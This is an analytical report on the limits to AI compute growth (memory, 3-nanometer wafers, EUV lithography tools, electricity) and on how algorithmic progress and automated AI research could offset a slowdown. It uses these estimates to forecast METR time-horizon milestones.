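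The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed almost every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies it as packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. The four largest American chip designers bought nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in the second half of 2025, but only about 11% of the advanced wafers. They could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they couldn't get much more HBM this way because almost nobody else was using it. Epoch AI expected the memory shortage to last through 2027. The shortage was so severe that customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines.

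Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) of SemiAnalysis instead rank wafers as the main constraint in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. All the main AI chips are moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026, and TSMC has no empty factory space for more machines. The researchers expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. They rank memory second and consider packaging tight but easing. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* also describes packaging as easing, citing a forecast that the shortfall would narrow from 20% to 10% during 2026, but it regards memory as the binding constraint.

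TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, was less optimistic about packaging. In July he still called it "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that all three were in short supply. By December, Wei was telling customers that he had no spare wafers and blaming the companies that make TSMC's machines (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*). TSMC has an interest in blaming its suppliers when it cannot meet demand, but SemiAnalysis also expects a shortage to emerge among them.

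Memory and 3-nanometer wafers appear to be the tightest constraints in 2026, though the evidence doesn't show which is tighter. For a forecast to 2030, their order matters less than how fast the supply of each can grow. So far AI has grown partly by taking over capacity that once served other products. In Chiam and colleagues' model, AI uses just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. That increase in share alone multiplies AI's supply of these wafers by more than 1.4. Taking the remaining 14% would multiply it by only another 1.16.

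AI chips can again take over production capacity from other chips when they move to the newer 2-nanometer lines, but after that their supply can grow only as fast as total factory capacity. In 2024, Epoch AI expected output of advanced wafers to grow by 5 to 20% a year. TSMC has since raised its investment to record levels, so growth may be faster, though new factories take two to three years to build.

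### Counting lithography machines

Patel expects the bottleneck to reach the machines themselves by 2028 or 2029. Fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the tools that produce it. He estimates the resulting limit for Nvidia's Rubin chips:

1. One gigawatt of Rubin chips requires about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometer processors, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 of memory.
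2. Each 3-nanometer wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. A tool handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or roughly 590,000 passes a year. A gigawatt of chips a year therefore occupies about 3.5 tools.
4. The industry has 250 to 300 tools. ASML makes about 70 a year now and might make 100 by 2030, for a total of about 700.
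5. If every tool worked only on AI chips, they could produce 200 GW of chips a year.

An output of 200 GW a year is well above the current level. If the United States has half of the world's AI capacity, as Epoch AI and EPRI assume, Patel's 20 GW implies about 40 GW of new capacity worldwide in 2026. To reach 200 GW a year by 2030, the power added each year would have to grow 1.5-fold annually. If chips also become 40% more efficient each year, new compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year, compared with the recent 2.5-fold. If AI gets only half of the tools, new compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

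AI companies could easily pay ASML to expand, since the 3.5 tools needed for a gigawatt of chips cost about $1.2 billion, while the finished data center costs about $50 billion. Patel explains the limit by saying that ASML depends on thousands of specialized suppliers, such as the company that makes its mirrors, and that they have been slow to believe in the demand. Capital Regime Intelligence's *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence*, an investor newsletter, has since reported that ASML plans to expand EUV capacity by about 30% in 2027, roughly twice the increase Patel assumed. If ASML stayed that far ahead of his projection, the world would have about 50 more tools by 2030, which would raise the ceiling only from 200 to about 215 GW a year.

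Patel also leaves out improvements in the tools' speed, which would raise the limit further. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that any single bottleneck would last long, since the industry has already worked around several. It could, for example, make AI chips in older fabs that need no EUV. By the interviewer's figures, chips of that generation perform about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as much newer ones, so old factories could add useful capacity, though the chips would use more electricity per operation.

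### Why larger projects may take longer

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that growth in compute would slow even if no resource ran out. Their reasons were that larger expansions depend on slower kinds of construction and that investors want to see results from one expansion before they pay for the next.

| What a developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
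|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho use these figures to estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. They expect investors to expand in stages and check the returns after each, because returns are uncertain and a mistaken thousandfold expansion would be ruinous. Each stage has to wait for the one before, so the delays add up, though in principle investors could order the whole expansion together and wait only once.

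OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. Starting from that trend, Edelman and Ho moved the projected date of a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. A simple calculation gives a similar result. It treats each 2.2-fold increase as one round of investment, which takes a year at the old pace. Each round adds 0.34 orders of magnitude and therefore 0.34 years to the lead time, so the first five rounds take 1.3, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.7 years. They bring the cluster to about $770 billion after ten years instead of five. By the last round, growth has slowed from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold a year, which is still faster than linear.

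The date depends heavily on the added year, which the two authors call a best guess. They also consider it plausible that lead times grow by only four months for each tenfold increase, in which case five rounds would take less than seven years. Builders can sometimes move much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and a government that treated AI as a national emergency could pay for many stages at once. Investors may also learn to judge returns without waiting for each new model to reach customers. The argument concerns a company's total compute, so training runs could keep growing fivefold for another year or two if they took a larger share of it.

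Evidence since then favors the shorter lead times. Epoch AI now finds that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in about 2.1 years. These sites cost $40–50 billion each, more than the very large data centers in the table, but take only as long to build as the low end of the range for those centers. Spending has not slowed either. Edelman and Ho based their 2.2-fold trend on OpenAI's annual compute spending, which had risen from about $6 billion to $13 billion. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times the 2025 figure.

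According to Patel, Anthropic signed up for less compute than it might need because it feared bankruptcy if revenue disappointed. Its revenue then rose so fast that it had to look for capacity from less reliable providers at higher prices. OpenAI committed earlier and ended up with more compute. This gives other developers a reason to order ahead, at least while demand is growing. The argument that investors' caution limits growth in compute remains stronger for fabs, which still take years to build and which AI companies do not control.

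### Limits on building and limits on the total

Some of these constraints limit how much capacity the world can add each year, and others limit how much it can have in total. If turbine makers can supply only a fixed number of gigawatts a year, AI's power supply grows linearly. If a country allows data centers no more than a tenth of its electricity, their power supply stops growing when they reach that share. A forecaster who mistakes the first kind of limit for the second will predict that growth stops when it would only slow.

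A limit on lithography machines is milder than either. If ASML made the same number of tools every year and they kept working, the number in use would grow linearly, and so would the output of chips per year. The total stock of chips would then grow roughly with the square of time. In the log-linear formula, the yearly gain from compute would still fall as 1/t, but it would be twice as large as with a linear stock:

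gain ≈ 0.87 × b / t

Chip output becomes constant only when the number of working tools stops rising.

Electricity limits how fast computing power can grow. Epoch AI assumes that world electricity demand outside AI grows 2.7% a year, which is equivalent to 70 to 85 GW of additional average supply each year. If generation grew at that rate and AI took the whole increase, the new supply could power less than half of the chips made each year under Patel's upper estimate of 200 GW. Chips made over eighteen months at the 200 GW rate would consume a tenth of the world's electricity. Chips have replaced electricity as the tightest constraint in 2026, but electricity could become the tightest again soon after 2030 if chipmakers expand as fast as Patel thinks possible and power companies do not.

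Even with a fixed supply of power, replacing old chips with more efficient ones would add compute. If chips performed 40% more operations per joule each year, compute would contribute about a fifth as much to progress as it does when training compute grows fivefold a year.

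## Estimating how far better algorithms make up for slower compute

Money, electricity and chips limit physical compute. The rest of the growth in effective compute comes from better algorithms, and nobody knows how fast they would improve if hardware growth slowed. This is the largest uncertainty in the forecast, because plausible estimates range from almost no progress to faster progress than before.

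### What a halt would leave

Training compute has grown fivefold a year, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved 3.5-fold a year. Together they raise effective compute by 0.70 + 0.54 = 1.24 orders of magnitude a year. If compute stopped growing, its contribution of 0.70 would disappear at once. Whether algorithms would keep improving at the same rate depends on where the improvements come from.

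If researchers would find better algorithms at the same rate on any amount of hardware, AI progress would continue at 44% of its old pace (0.54 / 1.24). But if they need experiments to find those algorithms, they also need compute. In the simplest model, experiments are the only input to research, so algorithmic progress is proportional to growth in compute and eventually stops once compute stops growing. If AI systems do the research and find improvements twice as fast as before, AI progress would continue at 88% of its old pace.

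The last column of the table applies the same reasoning to a milder slowdown, in which budgets level off but each dollar buys 49% more computation every year.

| Source of better algorithms | Compute stops growing | Compute grows 1.49× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that need no extra compute | 44% | 58% |
| Experiments only (long run) | 0% | 25% |
| AI research at twice the old pace | 88% | 101% |

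*(Overall pace of progress, as a share of the pace before the slowdown)*

Different assumptions about spending or chip supply shift the start of a slowdown by a few years, but whether anyone would notice the slowdown depends on which row of this table is right.

### How research effort turns into progress

Economists have a standard law for research output. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, a research organization, applies it to AI in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*:

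growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

A is the level of the technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. Economists usually put it below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some work. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes a value of 0.5 for research compute, so a company would need four times the compute to double its pace.

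The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, technology that is twice as good improves half as fast for the same effort. AI researchers have already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data.

For progress to stay steady, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, which gives

growth rate of A = (λ / β) × growth rate of R

Forecasters call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli measures effort by the number of research staff at leading companies, and estimates that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and effort about 2.4-fold. In natural logarithms, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86 a year, so r is about 1.07.

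The ratio becomes critical once AI does the research. On fixed hardware, an AI system that is twice as efficient supplies twice as much research labor, so R rises in proportion to A and the law becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next, but if it is below 1, progress slows over time even if every researcher is automated. An estimate of 1.07 is too close to 1 to be sure which is the case.

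### How fast algorithms have improved

Tadepalli's 2.5-fold rate, from October 2026, pools four estimates. He gives the most weight to one that measures the compute a model needs at run time to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. That compute has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, excluding hardware improvements. Because this figure comes from the prices of a few openly released models over a short period, he combined it with three estimates based on training. His range is 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

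In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that training efficiency improves 2-fold to 6-fold a year, based on a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues had published higher estimates in December 2025. They found that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) on their capability scale among frontier models. By their estimate of what compute adds, that is equivalent to a 6-fold increase in compute. For the models with the best algorithms for their size, the rate was 9-fold a year, with estimates from 3-fold to 40-fold.

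This spread matters even if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute at all. If compute stopped growing, AI would keep advancing at 30% of its old pace with algorithms improving 2-fold a year, 44% at 3.5-fold and 58% at 9-fold.

A rate of algorithmic progress measured while compute was growing may also not apply after that growth stops. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design it replaced. For models trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations the researchers tested, including the Transformer, together cut the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Extrapolating from their measured scaling curves, they calculate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for 2023, an early version of the Transformer alone cuts the compute needed by a factor of 352. Because it is extrapolated,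 the larger figure is much less certain than the smaller one.

If it is roughly right, a method can become more valuable as developers apply more compute to it. Part of what looks like algorithmic progress is then growth in compute, counted a second time, and a freeze in compute would remove that part too. The gains are also concentrated in a few large discoveries. The switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the measured improvement, counted in orders of magnitude, and most of the rest comes from the discovery that developers had been making models too large for their training data. A steady yearly rate is an average over these discoveries, so a forecaster cannot rely on it to predict when the next one will come.

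### A company with a tenth of the compute

In a 2026 analysis, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated that a company that lost 90% of its research compute would take about 6 times as long to progress between two levels of capability, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The estimate assumes that the company cuts final training runs, experiments and automated researchers in equal proportion. It compares this company with one that keeps all its compute but gets no more, so the gap would be larger if the other company's compute were still growing.

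Most models of AI progress multiply all the training a company has ever done by the efficiency of its current algorithms. That works while everything grows smoothly, but it gives strange answers after a sudden cut. Suppose a company has done 100 units of training, normally does another 100 each year, and has just doubled the efficiency of its algorithms. After the cut it can do only 10 units in the coming year. There are three ways to count its effective compute:

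1. Multiplying all training by the new efficiency gives (100 + 10) × 2 = 220. This treats the new methods as if they had improved training that finished years ago, and so understates the slowdown.
2. Reducing past training to a tenth as well gives (10 + 10) × 2 = 40. The company would suddenly have less than it started with, although it still has its best model.
3. Applying the new methods only to new training gives 100 + 10 × 2 = 120, compared with 300 if there had been no cut.

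The AI Futures Project uses the third method. A better algorithm raises the value of each FLOP spent from then on. A company with a tenth of the chips can spend only a tenth as many FLOPs, so its capability at first grows at a tenth of the old pace. Software then keeps improving faster than capability, and capability growth recovers until both grow at the same rate.

The size of the lasting slowdown, N, follows from setting those two growth rates equal:

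N = (f × 10^β)^(1 / (1 + β))

Here f is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β is again how fast ideas get harder to find. The AI Futures Project estimated from interviews and surveys that a tenfold increase in experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold. If f is 2.5, progress is 5 times slower when β is 1 and 6.3 times slower when β is 2. Progress would be only 2.5 times slower if β were zero, and the slowdown would approach a factor of ten if β were very large.

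Most of the uncertainty in N comes from the current rate of software progress, which the group puts at perhaps tenfold a year. Faster progress for a given growth in effort implies that ideas are getting harder to find more slowly, which means a lower β and a milder slowdown. The next most important source of uncertainty is how strongly research responds to experiment compute, for which the evidence is a poll of AI researchers. Using Gan's assumed value of 0.5 for this response would raise f from 2.5 to 3.2, making progress 5.6 times slower if β is 1 and 6.8 times slower if β is 2.

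A real cut in computing power would probably slow progress more than the analysis suggests. The analysis assumes that training is one continuous run that a company can always keep improving, but some advances require starting again from scratch, which takes far longer on a tenth of the hardware.

### When the slowdown would show

Research slows immediately when a company's compute is cut, but not when its compute merely stops growing, because the company still has as many chips for experiments as it had the day before. But it loses the growth in effort that used to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

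From the research law, if effort had been growing at a rate h (in natural logarithms) and then stops growing, the pace of algorithmic progress after t years is

pace = old pace / (1 + λ × h × t)

The AI Futures Project estimates that experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, so h is 1.1. The table's figures are calculated as if compute were the only research input. Those in the last column also leave out all growth in training compute.

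| Years after the freeze | Algorithmic progress, λ = 0.5 | Algorithmic progress, λ = 1 | All progress, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 1 | 65% | 48% | 28% |
| 2 | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| 5 | 27% | 15% | 12% |
| 10 | 15% | 8% | 7% |

*(Share of the pace before the freeze)*

After a year at λ = 0.5, algorithms that used to improve 3.5-fold a year would still improve about 2.2-fold a year. That rate is within the range of ordinary estimates, so nobody could be confident from the measured rate alone that algorithmic progress had slowed.

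How much a freeze delays progress also depends heavily on when it starts. In an informal run of the AI Futures Project's model, an AI system that can take over the company's programming arrives in 2030 by default. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. If they stop at the start of 2029, it arrives in March 2031, because by then the company already has most of the hardware it needs. The later freeze still slows the step from automated programming to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), which takes about four years instead of 1.3.

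### What the companies report

All of this leaves out research done by AI systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects similar figures from other companies. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work they completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Google reports using AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas.

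These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects the pace of progress to lag behind them. OpenAI's agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

METR instead measured Anthropic's results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the models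 Anthropic had in mid-July could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. If hardware contributed 0.70 orders of magnitude a year both before and after, everything else must have sped up by more than the total did. The contribution from everything else had to triple for the total to rise 1.9-fold, and nearly double for the total to rise 1.4-fold. If everything else continued at that faster pace with no growth in compute, overall progress would run at between 84% and 134% of its pace before October 2025.

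But Anthropic's spending on compute has been rising about fourfold a year, so the finding shows what AI researchers can do with a rapidly growing supply of chips. OpenAI's report has the same limitation. In August, the company's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but their compute had also grown significantly.

### The case for acceleration on fixed hardware

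Progress could speed up without new chips, the argument goes, because AI could greatly expand the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. Better algorithms would then let the same chips run more and better automated researchers, who would find further improvements.

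Whether this loop feeds itself depends on r. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives a more cautious median of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate after the initial jump. It also estimates that algorithms could improve by a further 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching their limits, though it describes this estimate as involving a fair amount of guesswork.

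Tadepalli's model allows for partial automation of research. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to improve in two ways at once. It has to become able to do more of the research tasks, or the remaining human work will hold up the rest. It also has to do each task with less compute, because a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. He estimates the first kind of improvement from METR's time horizons and the lengths of research tasks. At his central values, it is comfortably fast enough, while the gain in efficiency is barely sufficient.

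When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, progress kept accelerating in 49% of 200,000 simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency gains. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined. The AI Futures Project's analysis of the tenfold cut is most sensitive to nearly the same quantity, so measuring algorithmic progress better would improve these forecasts more than anything else.

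### The case that experiments hold it back

Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs automated researchers. It leaves out the compute they would need to test their ideas, and this is where the argument for acceleration is weakest. A common way to represent the problem is

research = (½ × labor^ρ + ½ × experiments^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Labor and experiments both start at 1. A negative ρ means each is of limited use without the other. With ρ at −0.4, even unlimited labor speeds up research only 5.7-fold if the number of experiments stays fixed. With ρ at −0.2, the limit is 32-fold. Similarly, in the AI Futures Project's model, better programming alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold.

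Estimates of how well labor can replace compute range from hardly at all to quite easily, so they do not settle what ρ is. One argument for a value close to zero is that the ratio of researchers to chips has changed by orders of magnitude over the past decade without either becoming useless. The usual reply is that total compute is the wrong thing to count. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% of the compute of the largest training run. The number a company can afford is then

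experiments = 100 × total research compute / compute of the largest run

Training runs have grown at least as fast as total compute, so the number of large experiments that compute can support has probably not risen. We can therefore infer little from history about what would happen if labor grew a thousandfold without a similar increase in large experiments. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs.

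It is unclear whether new algorithms have to be tested at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* treats this as one of the main points of disagreement, because research would depend on the supply of compute if advances showed their value only at large scale. The Transformer results above suggest that at least some important advances are of this kind. But researchers can often predict the behavior of large models from small ones, which is why scaling laws exist, and automated researchers might get better at it. Also, if research were strictly limited by the scarcer of compute and labor, a company with OpenAI's chips and a staff who thought ten times more slowly would gain almost nothing from more compute. That would be odd, because the company could clearly use the chips to test thousands of designs automatically.

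In August OpenAI restricted work on its new Astra model for security reasons, and the chips assigned to Astra-class models in the affected kind of training fell by a further 59% in a week. Teams working on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, as one would expect if experiments were waiting for chips. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks disappear.

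*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. According to Lorica, that judgment covers the next year, when hardware will almost certainly keep growing.

Estimates also differ on how much speeding up labor helps today. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, guessing that about a 5-fold speed-up in researchers' work would be enough. METR's later finding fits Redwood's view better, unless the productivity gain had grown enormously by then.

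The evidence suggests that algorithms will keep improving at least as fast over the next few years as they did before 2025, even if hardware growth slows. It gives much weaker support for a decade of rapid progress on a fixed amount of hardware, which no company has tried.

### A six-week delay to one training run

A delay at Anthropic offers a small test of how forecasters think about lost training time. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the main stage of training in which a model learns from a huge body of data, by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces his explanation that Anthropic wanted better protection for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and better alignment, and was not responding to any incident.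 Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Responding to the essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days (Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both judgments can be right, since a company can lose its lead over a rival because of a delay that barely slows the field. Anthropic also keeps its chips during the delay, so it can run experiments and use the findings in the eventual training run. The tenfold cut is much more damaging because it permanently reduces compute for both experiments and training.

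Restricting the use of new AI models in research has a larger effect in the same group's model. Anthropic has also committed to waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for its own research, and Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are longer than the waits because the rule applies to every new model, but they are still short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

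## Projecting capability along a slower compute path

Forecasters need a rule for turning estimated growth rates of compute and algorithms into dates for future AI capabilities. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule: METR's time horizon grows in proportion to compute. If compute growth halves, growth in the horizon halves too.

### A rule linking compute to task length

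The rule is based on two trends up to 2025. The time horizon doubled about every seven months, and the compute that developers used for research and training grew at a steady rate. To estimate the growth in compute, the researchers reconstructed OpenAI's spending since 2018 from its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, leaving out the cost of serving customers. They then converted dollars into FLOP, which took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI had used and what it had paid for them.

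Let C be training compute, E experiment compute and A the efficiency of algorithms. The model has two equations:

horizon = F(A × C)

growth rate of A = δ × E^λ / A^β

F can be any smooth function of effective compute. The second equation is the law of research output from the previous section, with experiment compute as the only input. If E grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If C and E both grow at rate g, then

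growth rate of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Since the horizon and compute both grew at constant rates, γ must have been constant, and that is only true if F is a power law. If the power law continues to hold, the forecast needs one line:

future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

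The second equation also rules out runaway software progress, because automated researchers cannot find better algorithms any faster without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and his co-authors accept that their forecast would stop applying once such a runaway began.

The two facts alone only weakly support the rule. Many things grew steadily between 2018 and 2025, including research staff, and a model built on any of them could fit the same trend. A better test would vary compute while holding methods fixed.

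### The test on Llama and Qwen

That test used two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families.

Most of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores. The Llama models were run on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR usually runs them. This gave 30 data points. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

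The lines flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same amount of text, which left the largest with too little data for its size. To correct for this, the researchers used DeepMind's scaling law to calculate how much compute each model would have needed to reach the same loss with the best balance of size and data. The fit improved to 0.949, with a slope of about 0.45.

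With that slope, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. The factor of 2.8 is at the low end of the 2.8 to 5.5 range from Ho and colleagues' comparison of Llama models. The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in the horizon that does not come from more compute must come from better methods. That estimate is the 3.5-fold a year used earlier, with a 95% interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

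The test covers about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it is limited evidence. Scores from the same model on several benchmarks are not independent, so the 30 points amount to two examples of scaling up a model family. Both families date from 2024, and neither was trained to reason at length. In Fithian's reanalysis, difficulty for AI systems barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes, so a slope measured partly within that range would be too steep for longer tasks.

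### Why harder milestones slip further

To get dates, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, assumed that computation per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018, and extended the 2029–2030 growth rate into later years. On this path, compute grows at roughly the old rate until about 2028 and then slows.

On the slower compute path, AI reaches a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches that horizon seven years later than on the old trend.

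Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress they require falls after the slowdown starts. If the pace then drops to a fraction f of its old value,

delay = (old date − start of slowdown) × (1/f − 1)

If progress slows to a quarter of its previous pace at the start of 2028, a milestone that was due at the start of 2029 slips by three years, and one that was due at the start of 2030 slips by six.

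Requiring higher reliability has the same effect as requiring a longer task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that 80% horizons are about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, a gap of 2.3 doublings, or 16 months of progress at the old pace. In the forecast, this gap adds about three years to the delay, which implies that progress after the slowdown is roughly a third as fast as before.

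Two variants test the assumptions. In the first, research also depends on human staff, who count for two thirds of research input. OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year, so compute still drives most of the growth, and halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI agents increased research labor tenfold a year while compute grew fivefold, the same equation would give a cut of about 30%. The equation may overstate how much the extra labor would help, because it lets labor replace experiments without limit.

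The second variant lets γ fall as compute grows, to reflect the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data. The fit improves slightly, to 0.972, but the delays become much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and his co-authors therefore treat their main delays as a minimum if returns diminish in this way, and as a maximum if returns increase.

### Newer measurements of the horizon

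METR had begun to run out of sufficiently long tasks by the time the forecast appeared. The tasks behind the original trend mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks. An online summary, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, reports that the new version cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes.

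The longer suite was hard enough to measure the best models well for only a few weeks. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the interval is so wide because the model solved nearly every task, and because the human completion times for many of the longest tasks were guessed, not measured.

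METR published its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, along with an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. In the title of their November update, Kinniment and colleagues said that capabilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure." They found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the new tests of judgment.

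The ECI can fill the gap only roughly. GPT-5 scored 150 and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. If 5 points still meant a doubling of the horizon, the current record of 174 would correspond to about 64 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) criticizes a different conversion, which gives September's leading models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability is usually about five times as long, which would be over 130 hours.

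METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it often rests on a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included that uncertainty in the calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

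A 2.3-fold error equals 1.2 doublings of the horizon. It shifts a forecast by about eight months while the horizon doubles every seven months, and by nearly three years if growth slows to a quarter of that pace.

### What the new inputs do to the forecast

Every milestone arrives sooner if time horizons double faster. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, a 131-day doubling time leads to 167 hours, or about one working month, in June 2027. Starting instead from either end of the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 gives dates from mid-2026 to late 2027. If any of these dates is right, models will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability before the slowdown in compute growth begins, so the slowdown could delay only harder milestones.

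How much they slip depends on why the doubling time shortened. Growth in training compute didn't speed up, so a forecaster who keeps γ at 0.45 and compute growth at fivefold a year has to conclude that algorithms now improve about 14-fold a year, four times the paper's estimate. A forecaster using the proportional rule can't represent that change directly, and can only raise the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth and assume the new ratio will last.

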